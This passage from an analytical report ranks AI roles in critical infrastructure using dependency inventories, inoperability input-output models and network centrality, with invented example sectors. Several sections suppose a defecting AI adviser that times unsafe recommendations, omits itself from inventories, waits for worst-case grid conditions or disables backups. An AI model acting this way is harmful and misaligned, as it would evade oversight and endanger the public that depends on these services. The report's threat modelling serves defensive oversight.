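As Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI systems also depend on the infrastructure they help to run, since they need data centers, electricity, water and telecommunications. If the grid adviser runs in a data center that draws power from the grid it advises on, a long blackout could outlast the data center's backup generators, and the operators would lose the adviser while they were trying to restore power. An adviser that caused a blackout might also cut off its own electricity, but that would do little to deter it if copies of it were running elsewhere.

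In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky argues that recent technology outages have shown how poorly people understand the consequences of digital infrastructure failures, and he wants the systems behind AI mapped and stress-tested. Such a map would need some links that analysts have not usually included.

Thapa and colleagues, most of whose review deals with security at a system-wide level, work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review article.) They argue that the four kinds of link from the 2001 scheme do not fully capture the connections that AI creates through software. Their review suggests at least four things to look for:

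- **Shared models.** Two utilities that have never exchanged anything may rely on the same model.
- **Data flows.** One AI system's output may be another's input. A bad demand forecast can lead to bad decisions about which power plants to run, and those can interact with the equipment that protects the grid from overload.
- **Update channels.** Whoever can change a model, or the documents it consults, can change how it behaves in every place that uses it, including places that tested it carefully beforehand.
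- **Undocumented use.** Staff may use AI tools without approval, which the review calls *shadow AI*. They might paste operational data into a public chatbot while troubleshooting, for example, or use it to write code.

The cyber and logical categories are broad enough to include all of these links, but the way people make the maps can leave them out. An analyst who asks each utility which other services it needs will hear about electricity and telephone lines, and may never hear the name of a model developer.

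The review also argues that AI makes failures spread faster. According to the review, physical failures can take hours to spread between services, which gives operators time to respond, while automated decisions spread failures before anyone can investigate. The difference is smaller for electricity, where failures can already cascade faster than operators can react. It matters more for services such as water, where tanks and slow-moving equipment have traditionally given people time.

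Evidence for this is thin. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 concern new abilities to attack or defend infrastructure, and only 23 concern how failures spread between systems, though a source could count under both headings. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and attribute this to the difficulty of observing such failures. They also caution that the counts show what people have written about, not how often events occur. The four links are therefore better used as questions for an inventory than as explanations of past outages.

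The review is also mainly concerned with people who use AI as a weapon or tamper with it. It covers AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives, but leaves out speculative risks without a concrete mechanism. Most of the links would work the same way if an AI system defected.

### How approval weakens

Human authority over an AI system can weaken without any change in the rules. Thapa and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined AI assistant that helps a transmission company diagnose faults and plan maintenance, drawing on engineering manuals, past incident reports and notices from suppliers. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but appears to follow procedure. A tired operator with incomplete information accepts it.

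Human approval was formally required throughout, and the records would show that a person made the decision. The operator would be worse off if the assistant itself were defecting, because it could choose when to make the recommendation and which facts to present with it, and a check of its sources would find no tampering.

The gap between formal and effective control has several causes. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, a habit called *automation bias* that long predates current AI. Persuasive explanations may strengthen it. Some systems also act faster than anyone can review, so the person meant to approve an action can only notice it afterward. Operators who seldom do a task themselves gradually lose the skill to tell good advice from bad. This loss of skill also lengthens the fallback time, so it affects two columns of the inventory.

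These weaknesses are likely to be worst in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI built to handle statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with cascading failures that go beyond its training. Operators would then have less time than usual to question its advice, even though they would have more reason to. The correlated failure Christiano describes also begins in a crisis, so an analyst should judge approval by how well it would work in one.

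Both papers recommend restricting what AI systems can do on their own. The CSIRO paper recommends read-only access where possible, narrow permissions, a quick way to reverse changes, and a separation between systems that advise and systems that operate equipment. These restrictions also make an inventory easier to trust, because an engineer can test whether an account is read-only much more easily than whether a supervisor is paying attention.

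### How inventories go wrong

An inventory compiled by asking managers will miss the AI tools they don't know about. Staff who use an unapproved tool have a reason not to report it, and a supplier may add an AI feature to software the company bought years earlier. It may also be unclear who is responsible for asking. A participant in the CSET workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another.

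Analysts can compare managers' answers with purchase records and network traffic, and promise not to punish people who come forward. Thapa and colleagues suggest offering approved alternatives, which would give staff less reason to hide what they use. The inventory should also not depend on the systems it describes. Many companies would ask an AI system to search their networks and fill in the table, but a defecting system could leave itself out or understate its access. People should at least check a sample of entries by hand, including some accounts that the system reported as harmless.

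A "yes" in the approval column may mean that a person reviews the AI's recommendations carefully or just clicks a button. Drills are a better test of this than the share of recommendations that operators reject, because a low share might only mean that the advice is good. Trainers can plant unsafe recommendations in a simulator and count how many the operators catch.

If the operators who work with the grid adviser caught 80% of its unsafe recommendations, a defecting adviser that made five attempts and needed only one to get through would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of success. This assumes that operators judge each recommendation afresh. They would probably become suspicious after catching one or two, which would lower the adviser's chance. On the other hand, operators may be more alert in a drill than on an ordinary night shift, so a catch rate measured in a drill may be too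 high.

The water company buys its pump agent from a manufacturer, which may rent the model from a cloud company, which may license it from the developer. The water company's contract might name only the manufacturer. Sources quoted by Thapa and colleagues report that vendors often fail to disclose where the models in their products come from, and that legal and contractual barriers can prevent customers from investigating. One proposed remedy is an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models, data and software in a product. The tools for making these lists are still immature, and even a complete list would show only where the parts came from, not whether they behave safely.

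A supplier can also replace the model after the inventory is finished, perhaps to save money. Contracts could require suppliers to name the model and give notice of any change. If a supplier refuses, analysts can still work out how much the missing information matters. Suppose an inventory has 20 roles, of which five use Model A, four use Model B, three use Model C and eight use a model the supplier won't identify. Model A could then be used in anywhere from five to 13 roles. If the ranking is much the same at both extremes, the analysts can leave the question open. Otherwise, they should press those suppliers for an answer before refining anything else.

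## Measuring how disruption spreads between sectors

The inventory's reach column counts only the people a role affects directly. A blackout also stops water pumps and card readers, so an AI system working in electricity could harm many people who don't appear in its row. The *inoperability input-output model* is a common way to estimate that wider harm, and it requires little more than a table of how much each sector depends on the others. *Inoperability* is the share of normal output that a service has lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

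### From trade to inoperability

The model began in economics. Wassily Leontief won the 1973 Nobel Prize for describing an economy as a set of industries that buy from each other, as Santos and Haimes note in *Input–Output Modeling for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*. Leontief's equation is:

x = Ax + c

Here x lists the total output of every industry. Each entry aᵢⱼ in the table A is the amount that industry j needs from industry i to make one unit of its output. Final demand, c, is what households, governments and foreign customers buy. Everything an industry makes goes either to other industries or to final buyers.

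In 2001 Haimes and Jiang adapted this equation to describe failures. The later version based on trade data follows from a little algebra. Let p be the output that industries planned and d the final demand they expected, so that p = Ap + d. After a disruption, actual output x and actual demand c still satisfy x = Ax + c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

p − x = A(p − x) + (d − c)

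The next step is to divide each industry's line by its planned output. The left side becomes qᵢ = (pᵢ − xᵢ)/pᵢ, which is the industry's inoperability. If a sector planned to produce $100 worth of goods and produced $90 worth, its inoperability is 0.1. Each coefficient becomes aᵢⱼ × pⱼ/pᵢ, and the last term becomes (dᵢ − cᵢ)/pᵢ. Reusing the letters A and c for these rescaled quantities gives the inoperability model:

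q = Aq + c

q lists the inoperability of every sector, and c lists the losses that the original disruption causes directly. The entry aᵢⱼ is the fraction of sector j's inoperability that passes to sector i. If aᵢⱼ is 0.4 and sector j stops completely, sector i loses 40% of its output.

Because q appears on both sides, finding it takes one more step. Moving Aq to the left gives (I − A)q = c, and so:

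q = (I − A)⁻¹c

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, the equivalent of dividing. The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ + …. When this sum is multiplied by the direct loss, the first term gives the direct loss itself, the second gives the loss it causes in other sectors, the third gives the loss that those losses cause, and so on. The total is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in absolute value, which means the losses eventually die away.

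### Four invented sectors

The invented country has four sectors with these dependencies. Each cell shows what the row's sector loses when the column's sector fails.

| Sector that loses output | Electricity fails | Communications fail | Water fails | Payments fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Communications | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

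Suppose a disruption directly removes 10% of the electricity supply. Writing E, C, W and P for the four inoperabilities, the table gives:

- C = 0.5E
- W = 0.4E + 0.1C = 0.45E
- E = 0.1 + 0.2C + 0.1W = 0.1 + 0.145E

The last line gives E = 0.1/0.855, or about 0.117. Electricity loses nearly 12% of its output, up from the initial 10%, because the disruption it causes in communications and water reduces its own output further. Communications lose 0.058 and water 0.053. Payments lose 0.3E + 0.6C, or 0.070. The four losses add up to 0.298, so each unit of direct loss in electricity becomes 2.98 units across the four sectors.

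The same calculation for the other sectors gives:

| One unit of direct loss in | Electricity | Communications | Water | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.17 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 2.98 |
| Communications | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| Water | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 1.30 |
| Payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Payments depend on the other sectors more than any other sector does (their row in the first table adds up to 0.9), but they are the least able to spread harm, because no other sector depends on them. Ranking sectors by how often they fail would probably put payments first instead of last, since the payment system would go down in nearly every crisis. Their total of 1.00 means only that damage to payments would not spread to other sectors. An AI system that could stop all payments might still do more damage than one that could remove 5% of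 the electricity.

### Where the coefficients come from

The easiest source for A is trade data. In *An Input-Output Framework for Assessing Disaster Impacts on Nashville Metropolitan Region*, Santos builds a table of 65 sectors from US Bureau of Economic Analysis statistics. Statistical agencies compile such figures carefully and update them, which makes them an attractive alternative to guessing.

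The trade version measures dependence in the wrong direction for this purpose. The rescaled coefficient aᵢⱼ × pⱼ/pᵢ is the share of industry i's output that industry j buys, so it shows how much a supplier loses when a customer stops buying rather than how much the customer loses when the supplier fails. If water companies buy 3% of a country's electricity and power companies buy 1% of its water, a complete blackout would reduce the water supply by 1% in the trade-based model.

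Economists who use the model know about this limitation. Santos explains that the model represents a loss of supply as a "forced" reduction in demand, as though customers had chosen to go without. This makes it a poor basis for ranking AI roles, because most of the harm from defection in electricity or communications would pass from suppliers to customers. The model may still be tolerable for estimating a region's economic losses after a flood.

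Haimes and Jiang's original version had the direction right. Its coefficients described physical connections, so aᵢⱼ was 1 if j's failure was certain to stop i, and 0.5 if it would halve i's performance. But collecting that information takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems, according to *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences* (Sellevåg, 2021), a report from Norway's defense research institute.

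A practical compromise is to ask experts. Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna (2009) argue in *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model* that money is only one of many dimensions of dependency and that basing the analysis on it can make the results less reliable. They interviewed people who knew the Italian infrastructure sectors and recorded how confident each one was. Each expert fills in a row of the table. The interviewer should ask operators what they would lose if another service failed, since operators often find it hard to say what their own failure would do to everyone else.

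Sellevåg reproduces a scale for turning the answers into numbers. "Significant degradation" of a service in one region scores 0.05, being able to provide only some essential services nationwide scores 0.3, and a complete stop scores 0.5. It is odd that a complete stop scores only 0.5, when the physical version would make it 1. An analyst who used this scale as it stands might understate the strongest dependencies by half, and those matter most here. (The invented example uses the physical version's scale.)

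### Adding time

The static model gives the losses that a lasting disruption would eventually produce. It doesn't show how quickly they would build up or how long recovery would take. The dynamic version moves forward one step at a time:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

The expression in brackets is the gap between the inoperability that current conditions would produce in each sector and the inoperability that sector has now. K contains a recovery rate, kᵢ, for each sector, and at every step the sector closes a fraction kᵢ of its gap. Once the direct loss ends, the damaged sector's gap becomes negative and the sector starts to recover.

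Experts can estimate kᵢ from how long a repair would take. If a sector needs 30 days to go from complete failure to 5% inoperability, then kᵢ is ln(1/0.05)/30, or about 0.1 a day. (If a sector's failure also feeds on itself, the formula divides this by 1 − aᵢᵢ.)

For an AI role, c(t) can account for fallback time. The direct loss from a defecting system continues until people have removed it and taken over its work, whereas a storm's direct damage ends when the storm passes.

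Sellevåg tried the dynamic model on 13 invented sectors. He disrupted electricity, communications, satellites and finance in turn, for 12 hours each, and added up the resulting inoperability across all sectors over time. During the outage, disrupting finance produced a slightly higher total than disrupting electricity (0.959 against 0.953). By the time all sectors had recovered, the total was higher for electricity (9.4 against 7.1).

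Sellevåg found the first result somewhat surprising and took it to show the importance of indirect effects, but the detailed figures suggest that it came from the disrupted sectors' own losses. These made up almost all of each total, and finance's own loss was larger because the table had a larger coefficient for its effect on itself. The loss in the other 12 sectors was about 0.05 when electricity failed and 0.015 when finance did. Analysts measuring how much harm a sector spreads to others should report its own loss separately.

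The same experiment shows why it helps to distinguish sectors that suffer harm from those that spread it. When electricity failed, air transport was the worst affected of the other sectors. Yet shortening both sectors' recovery from seven days to five helped the system as a whole only a little more than shortening electricity's alone.

*Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025), a more detailed study from the Politecnico di Milano, models a power network and a water network that depend on each other. The power network is a standard engineering test case with 57 points, and the water network uses the layout of an electrical test case with 85 points.

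Clavijo Mesa and colleagues let the coefficient vary with the severity of the disruption, whereas the usual model keeps it constant. They ran 1,000 simulated disruptions for each direction of dependence and recorded how badly the second network was disrupted at different levels of damage to the first. The coefficient for water's dependence on power was 0.37 when the power network had lost between 30% and 50% of its output, and 0.93 when it had lost more than 70%.

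| Power lost | Water lost, fixed coefficient | Water lost, changing coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The comparison makes the fixed version look slightly worse than it should, because the researchers deliberately set its coefficient for severe damage. An intermediate value would have been closer at 50% but too low at 80%. No single value would have been right at both, since water's losses nearly quadrupled while power's rose by little more than half. If real networks behave similarly, a role that could halve a sector's output may have much less than half the leverage of one that could shut the sector down.

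Most of the water network's weakness came from one treatment plant that supplied all of it. Giving that plant a backup generator reduced the initial water loss after an 80% power failure from 0.75 to 0.45. Backup reservoirs for the three largest power suppliers reduced the power loss after an 80% water failure from 0.78 to 0.24. A table with one row per sector would not have shown where to put these backups, which is a reason to also look at networks in more detail.

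### How the ranking could change

Each total in the four-sector example adds up percentage losses, so a 10% loss of card payments counts the same as a 10% loss of drinking water. Measuring losses in money instead can change the order of the sectors without reflecting people's needs any better. Santos gives the example of a sector with $100 of output and an inoperability of 0.1, and another with $40 of output and an inoperability of 0.2. The second loses a larger share of its output, but the first loses more money ($10 against $8).

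It would be better to weight each sector by how much its loss would harm people. In the invented country, water overtakes electricity at the top of the ranking if losing a given share of the water supply is more than 4.2 times as bad as losing the same share of any other service. That isn't an extreme weight for a long outage. Analysts should probably report the weights at which their ranking would change, since readers may disagree about the weights more than about the dependencies.

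The model is also linear, so doubling the direct loss doubles every effect. This may be accurate enough for small disruptions, but a complete loss of electricity gives electricity an inoperability of 1.17, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. Many studies that use trade data avoid the problem by limiting direct losses to 10%, partly because a larger disruption would change how the economy works and make the coefficients wrong. These studies therefore don't properly cover large power cuts or telecommunications failures, as Sellevåg acknowledges, and those are the cases in which leverage would be highest.

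Linearity also means that the effects of two disruptions add up. Removing 10% of electricity and 10% of communications together produces a total of 0.298 + 0.233 = 0.531, even if each sector is the other's backup and losing both would do extra harm. The model therefore can't identify combinations that are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

Stocks and substitutes could also change the ranking. The basic model leaves out water tanks, batteries and diesel generators, any of which may keep a service running for hours after a power cut. If the invented country's phone networks can run on batteries for six hours and its water companies on full tanks for longer, both sectors' dependencies on electricity are zero for the first six hours. A unit of direct loss in electricity then produces a total loss of only 1.30, while a unit in communications produces 1.97. Communications therefore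 rank first during those hours, and electricity moves into first place once the batteries are flat and the tanks are low.

One remedy is to let the coefficients vary with time. *Time-varying input-output inoperability model* (Conte, Oliva and Setola, 2013) does this using operators' experience of their backup arrangements. A simpler remedy is to make a separate table for each length of outage. Sellevåg recommends seven tables, for outages ranging from less than two hours to more than a week. For AI roles, an analyst could use the fallback time to choose the table.

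Either remedy depends on the backups working. If the AI system that defects also decides when to fill the tanks or test the batteries, the estimates should allow for those reserves being unavailable.

### What the incident record shows

The model will produce a cascade from almost any table of dependencies, so it helps to check how often cascades happen in practice. A team led by Eric Luiijf studied a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world, updated daily from news reports. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) first analyzed the European incidents, when the whole database held more than 2,375. The database had grown to over 4,500 incidents by the time of *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010), which used data up to June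 2009.

Both analyses found that fewer sectors start cascades than many dependency models suggest. In the statistics that Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite, most cascades started in energy or information and communications technology. Luiijf and colleagues also found that the news reports hardly ever mentioned interdependencies, in which disruption returns to the sector where it began.

The first finding suggests that a realistic table would have large numbers in two columns and small ones elsewhere. The invented table fits this pattern only because its numbers were made up to look plausible, so the match doesn't support them. If an expert panel produces a table with large numbers everywhere, the panel should be asked for examples.

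The second finding is a reason to check how much a ranking depends on feedback. If electricity loses nothing when communications or water fails, the totals are 2.55 for electricity, 1.70 for communications, and 1.00 each for water and payments. The top two sectors stay in order, and electricity's total falls by only about a seventh. Long cascades are rare in the record, so the calculation can also be limited to two links, which makes even less difference. Electricity falls from 2.98 to 2.69, and all four sectors keep their places. In this example at least, direct dependencies matter much more than long chains, so experts' time is better spent on getting the direct dependencies right.

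The record of past cascades is a biased guide to defection because, in nearly all of these incidents, the people and machines at the next link were presumably working to stop the failure from spreading. Cascades that ended after one or two links may have ended because somebody started a generator or rerouted traffic. If AI systems held those jobs and defected at the same time, as in Christiano's story, a new cascade could spread further than past ones did.

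### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply on April 28, 2025. A 49-member expert panel investigated, and ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the panel's final report in March 2026. The trade publication Digital Substation gives the main figures. The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the collapse took about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the power each country was using. Operators needed 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

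These figures are hard to fit into the dynamic model, which uses the same rate for failure and recovery. If Spain's 16 hours are the time it took to get back to 95% of normal supply, then k is ln(20)/16, or about 0.19 an hour. After a complete direct loss, a grid with that k would also take 16 hours to lose 95% of its supply. Spain's grid took about 90 seconds, more than 600 times faster. An analyst should use a separate and much higher rate for failure, at least for electricity. Otherwise the model would overstate the time people have to respond by hours.

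Coefficients can also differ a lot between neighbors. Portugal's supply failed completely along with Spain's. France is also connected to Spain, but TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records only brief disturbances in a small area of the southwest. In a table with one row for each country's grid, Portugal's dependency on Spain would have been close to 1 that day and France's close to 0, a difference that a map of the connections alone would not have shown.

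The panel blamed a combination of many factors inside the grid, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that quickly reduced their output or disconnected. The inoperability model can't represent these factors, so it would start by treating the whole event as a direct loss of 1 in electricity.

The blackout could still help fill in electricity's column of the table. The Expert Panel (2026) set out to explain how the grid failed and how operators restored it. To estimate coefficients, an analyst would also need to know when phone networks, water pumps, trains and card payments stopped in each area, and which of them had backup power. Hourly records would be ideal, because a service that failed at once and one that failed when its batteries ran out need different entries.

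For AI roles, the larger gap is in estimating c, the direct loss each role could cause. The multiplier of 2.98 is the same for every role in electricity, so the later ranking of AI roles in this example will need a separate estimate of c for each one, which has to come from engineers who know the equipment. Even explaining a failure that had already happened took the 49 people on the Iberian investigation most of a year.

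## Ranking points in a network by their position

The inoperability model gives every role in electricity the same multiplier, so analysts can't use it to distinguish an AI system at a major substation from one at the end of a rural line. They can do so with network analysis, which requires only a map of what connects to what. They draw the system as points joined by links, then give each point a *centrality*, a score for its position among the links. For power grids, this is enough to pick out points that matter more than average, but not to predict how much damage a particular loss would do. Experiments on groups of AI agents have so far given similar results.

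### Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality

The simplest centrality is *degree*, the number of links a point has. If aᵢⱼ is 1 when points i and j share a link and 0 when they don't, the degree of point i is:

kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

*Betweenness* measures how often a point lies on the shortest routes between other points:

bᵢ = Σ σₛₜ(i)/σₛₜ

The sum covers every pair of other points, s and t. σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between them, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. If a pair has two shortest routes and one passes through i, that pair adds ½ to i's score.

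*Eigenvector centrality* gives a point a high score if its neighbors have high scores:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. Each point's score depends on its neighbors' scores, and a computer can usually find them all by giving every point a score of 1, replacing each score with the sum of its neighbors' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the proportions settle.

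Suppose the invented country has eight telephone exchanges, A to H, joined by ten cables: A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–D, C–E, D–F, E–F, F–G and G–H.

| Exchange | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4.5 |
| E | 3 | 4.5 |
| F | 3 | 10.5 |
| G | 2 | 6 |
| H | 1 | 0 |

Exchange A has the most links but ranks fifth on betweenness, where F is far ahead. Every call between the five exchanges A to E and the two exchanges G and H has to go through F, and these calls account for 10 of F's 10.5 points. The other half-point comes from calls between D and E, which can go through either A or F. A ranks first on eigenvector centrality, as it does on degree, and F's score is about 65% of A's.

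The scores differ because they measure different things. Degree shows how many others a point affects directly. Betweenness shows how much traffic would need another route if the point closed, assuming traffic takes the shortest route and every pair exchanges the same amount. If A closes, the other seven exchanges can still reach each other, but if F closes, G and H lose contact with the rest. Eigenvector centrality shows where a small disturbance would grow fastest if each point passed it on to all its neighbors. An AI system that sent out false alarms might therefore do most harm at A, and one that blocked or altered messages between regions would do most harm at F.

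Each dependency runs one way, so an analyst ranking sources of harm should count only the links along which harm travels outward. The analyst can weight this count by adding up each sector's column in the inoperability model's four-sector table. Electricity's total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the totals for communications, water and payments are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. This ranking matches the one from the full calculation, though four sectors with made-up numbers are an easy case.

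All three centrality measures score each point separately. Losing either of the two highest-scoring points may cause much the same damage, so they are not necessarily the worst pair to lose. Finding harmful combinations therefore takes a separate search.

### When two networks need each other

A map of one network can also mislead because the network needs others to work. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out what happens in an idealized version of this problem:

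1. Take two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each has the same number of points, linked at random. Every point depends on one partner in the other network, and the partner depends on it in return.
2. Remove a random share of the points from one network. Their partners fail too.
3. Keep only the largest connected part of the first network. Points cut off from it fail, along with their partners.
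4. Do the same in the second network, which may have broken up in different places.
5. Go back and forth until nothing more fails.

Let k be the average number of links per point, p the share of points that survive the initial removal, and μ the share still working at the end. For a single random network:

μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))

The expression in parentheses is the chance that a point has at least one link to the surviving part. In the coupled version a point needs such a link in both networks, so the chance is squared:

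μ = p(1 − e^(−kμ))²

Squaring it changes how the system collapses. When μ is small, the right side of the single-network equation is about pkμ, so even a small surviving part can sustain itself if pk is above 1. In the coupled equation, the right side is about pk²μ², which is smaller than μ when μ is close to zero. A small surviving part would keep shrinking, so the system ends up with either a large working part or none.

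Two coupled random networks hold together only if pk is at least 2.46, where p is the fraction of points left after the initial removals and k is the average number of links per point. With no initial removals, they need an average of at least 2.46 links per point, compared with 1 for a single network. Just above that average, about 51% of the points keep working, and just below it they all fail. With an average of 4 links, a single network falls apart only after losing 75% of its points at random, but the coupled pair collapses after losing 39%.

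Uneven link counts make a single network more resistant to random failures but make coupled networks less resistant. In a single network, a random failure will probably hit a minor point, and the few points with a great many links (*hubs*) hold the rest together. In coupled networks, a hub may depend on a minor point in the other network and fail when that point is cut off. For a given average number of links, having more hubs also means having more points with few links, which are easy to disconnect. In simulations of networks that all averaged four links per point, Buldyrev and colleagues confirmed that coupled networks withstood fewer random losses when their link counts were more uneven.

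The model describes random failures and doesn't rank points, but it shows a weakness in rankings based on one network. A minor telephone exchange that a major control center relies on is as important as the control center, but it would score low in a ranking based on the telephone network alone. An analyst should therefore follow dependencies across sectors before calling any AI role minor.

The standard reply is that real services depend on each other only partly, and many have backups. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version in which some points can work alone, like communications servers with emergency power. The collapse was still sudden when 80% of the points depended on the other network, but when only 10% did, the working part shrank gradually as failures increased, much as in a single network.

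It also matters which points get the backups and how far apart the partners are. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reports that making the points with the most links independent helps considerably more than making random ones independent. In studies of grid-shaped networks, where points link only to their immediate neighbors, as they roughly do in many physical networks, the collapse is gradual if every partner is close by but sudden if some points, however few, depend on partners at random distances. A utility that relies on an AI model in a distant data center has a long-distance dependency, so a local generator may protect it less than the simpler version of the network model suggests.

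Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, also warn against applying the original model directly to power grids and their control systems. In the model, a point fails when it loses contact with the largest part of its network, but a section of a real grid can keep running on its own if it has enough generators. Operators sometimes split a grid deliberately to stop a cascade. The model shows that coupling can turn gradual decline into sudden collapse, but the figure of 2.46 is not a safety standard for any real network.

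### Testing position against physics

Power grids are a hard test for centrality because electricity divides among all the available routes instead of taking the shortest one. Each route's share depends on how easily it carries current, so a failure in one place can overload lines some distance away.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 points, and in a standard test network with 300. They removed up to ten points at a time, chosen in one of five ways: at random, or starting with the points that had the most links, the highest betweenness, the most power flowing through them or the least. They then measured the damage in three ways:

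- **Path length** is the average number of links on the shortest route between two points.
- **Connectivity loss** is the average share of the generators that a point can no longer reach.
- **Blackout size** is the amount of demand that goes unmet. It comes from a simplified physical model in which current finds new routes, overloaded equipment disconnects, and the process repeats until no overloads remain.

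Only blackout size takes account of physics. If the map were a good substitute, connectivity loss would rise and fall with it, but across individual simulations the correlation was mild:

| How the researchers chose the points | Correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size |
|---|---|
| Most links | 0.62 |
| Most power | 0.55 |
| Least power | 0.29 |
| At random | 0.21 |
| Highest betweenness | 0.14 |
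| All simulations | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that connectivity loss accounts for about 23% of the variation in blackout size. Many removals that reduced connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. At best, connectivity loss gave a rough minimum for blackout size.

Which points mattered most also depended on which of the three measures was used. Losing the points with the highest betweenness had the worst effect on path length, losing those with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, and losing those carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts. Losing ten of the points carrying the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random points and 5% for the ten carrying the least power.

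The 0.14 for betweenness means that, among those simulations, connectivity loss was nearly useless for predicting which blackouts would be large. Losing points with high betweenness still caused larger blackouts than losing random points did, and Hines and colleagues thought it would probably be cost-effective to protect substations with many links, high betweenness or heavy power flows. Position is therefore a reasonable basis for a shortlist, but it is a poor guide to how the points on that list should be ranked.

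In *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013), LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues studied how much physical detail an analyst needs. They took a small test grid with 24 points and 38 lines and removed the points one by one in 1,000 random orders, and the lines in another 1,000. They compared nine simple measures with a full calculation of power flow, which they treated as correct. Measures based only on the grid's map could give a reasonable average over many failures but were often badly wrong about individual ones. For example, if the grid split into two halves that each had enough generators, the size of the largest connected part fell sharply even though nobody had lost power.

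Two measures that use a little information about supply and demand came much closer to the full calculation than measures based only on the map. One adds up the demand at points that have no remaining connection to a power source. The other also divides each source's capacity among the points it can reach, but ignores the laws that govern electric current. The test covered one small grid with random failures and no cascades, so the size of the improvement may not carry over. An analyst mapping AI roles could probably improve a ranking in the same way by adding what each system can do and how many people it reaches, both of which are already in the inventory.

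The largest of these studies, *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017), modeled the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines, under 46 sets of conditions from different years, seasons and levels of demand. Each simulation removed three lines at random and tracked the overloads that followed.

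Under any one set of conditions, well below 1% of the lines were vulnerable to overloading in a cascade. In Texas, the average was 48 lines out of 7,637. The vulnerable lines tended to be in the well-connected core of the network, where many parallel routes make a line more likely to receive power diverted from elsewhere. Lines on the outer branches almost never overloaded, but even in the core, only 7% to 19% of lines ever did.

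These vulnerable lines fail during a cascade, but they don't necessarily start it. Large cascades were, however, disproportionately likely to begin near them. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same three researchers, adds that components often belong to surprisingly large groups that tend to fail together, which scores for single points can't capture.

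The set of vulnerable lines also changed with conditions. The sets overlapped more than expected by chance, but few lines were vulnerable under all conditions, and the average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100. The same disturbance could do nothing at one time and cause a large blackout at another. Averaging over conditions makes sense for accidents, but a defecting AI system could wait for bad conditions, so its role should be scored under the worst conditions it is likely to encounter.

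### What counts as a link between AI roles

To use centrality on AI roles, analysts first have to decide what a link is. The data flows and update channels that an inventory should ask about suggest two definitions:

- An *output link* runs from one role to another if the second AI system acts on what the first produces.
- A *settings link* runs from one role to another if the first AI system can change the second one's instructions, permissions, software or reference documents.

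In the invented country, one AI system forecasts electricity demand. The system that schedules power plants and the grid adviser both use its forecasts, so the forecaster has two output links. If 30 water companies install the pump manufacturer's updates, the AI system that writes them has 30 settings links, one to each company's pump agent. The pump agents may have no outgoing links, even though they operate equipment.

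Analysts should score the two kinds separately. The scheduler can compare an odd forecast with yesterday's demand and reject it, whereas a change to a pump agent's settings could remove the very checks that would have caught the problem. (Settings links are also more relevant to the question of which points would let someone steer a whole network, which has its own mathematics and bears on control more than on outages.)

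Using the same model in two roles creates no path between them, so centrality measures would not reveal the connection. It is better to label each point with the model it uses. Links that require a person's approval are weaker, and drills can be used to estimate how much weaker. The map should also include links that each system could create with its current access, even if it doesn't use them in normal work.

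### How errors spread among AI agents

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether position predicts damage in groups of language-model agents that pass messages to each other. All used simulated tasks, and none involved infrastructure.

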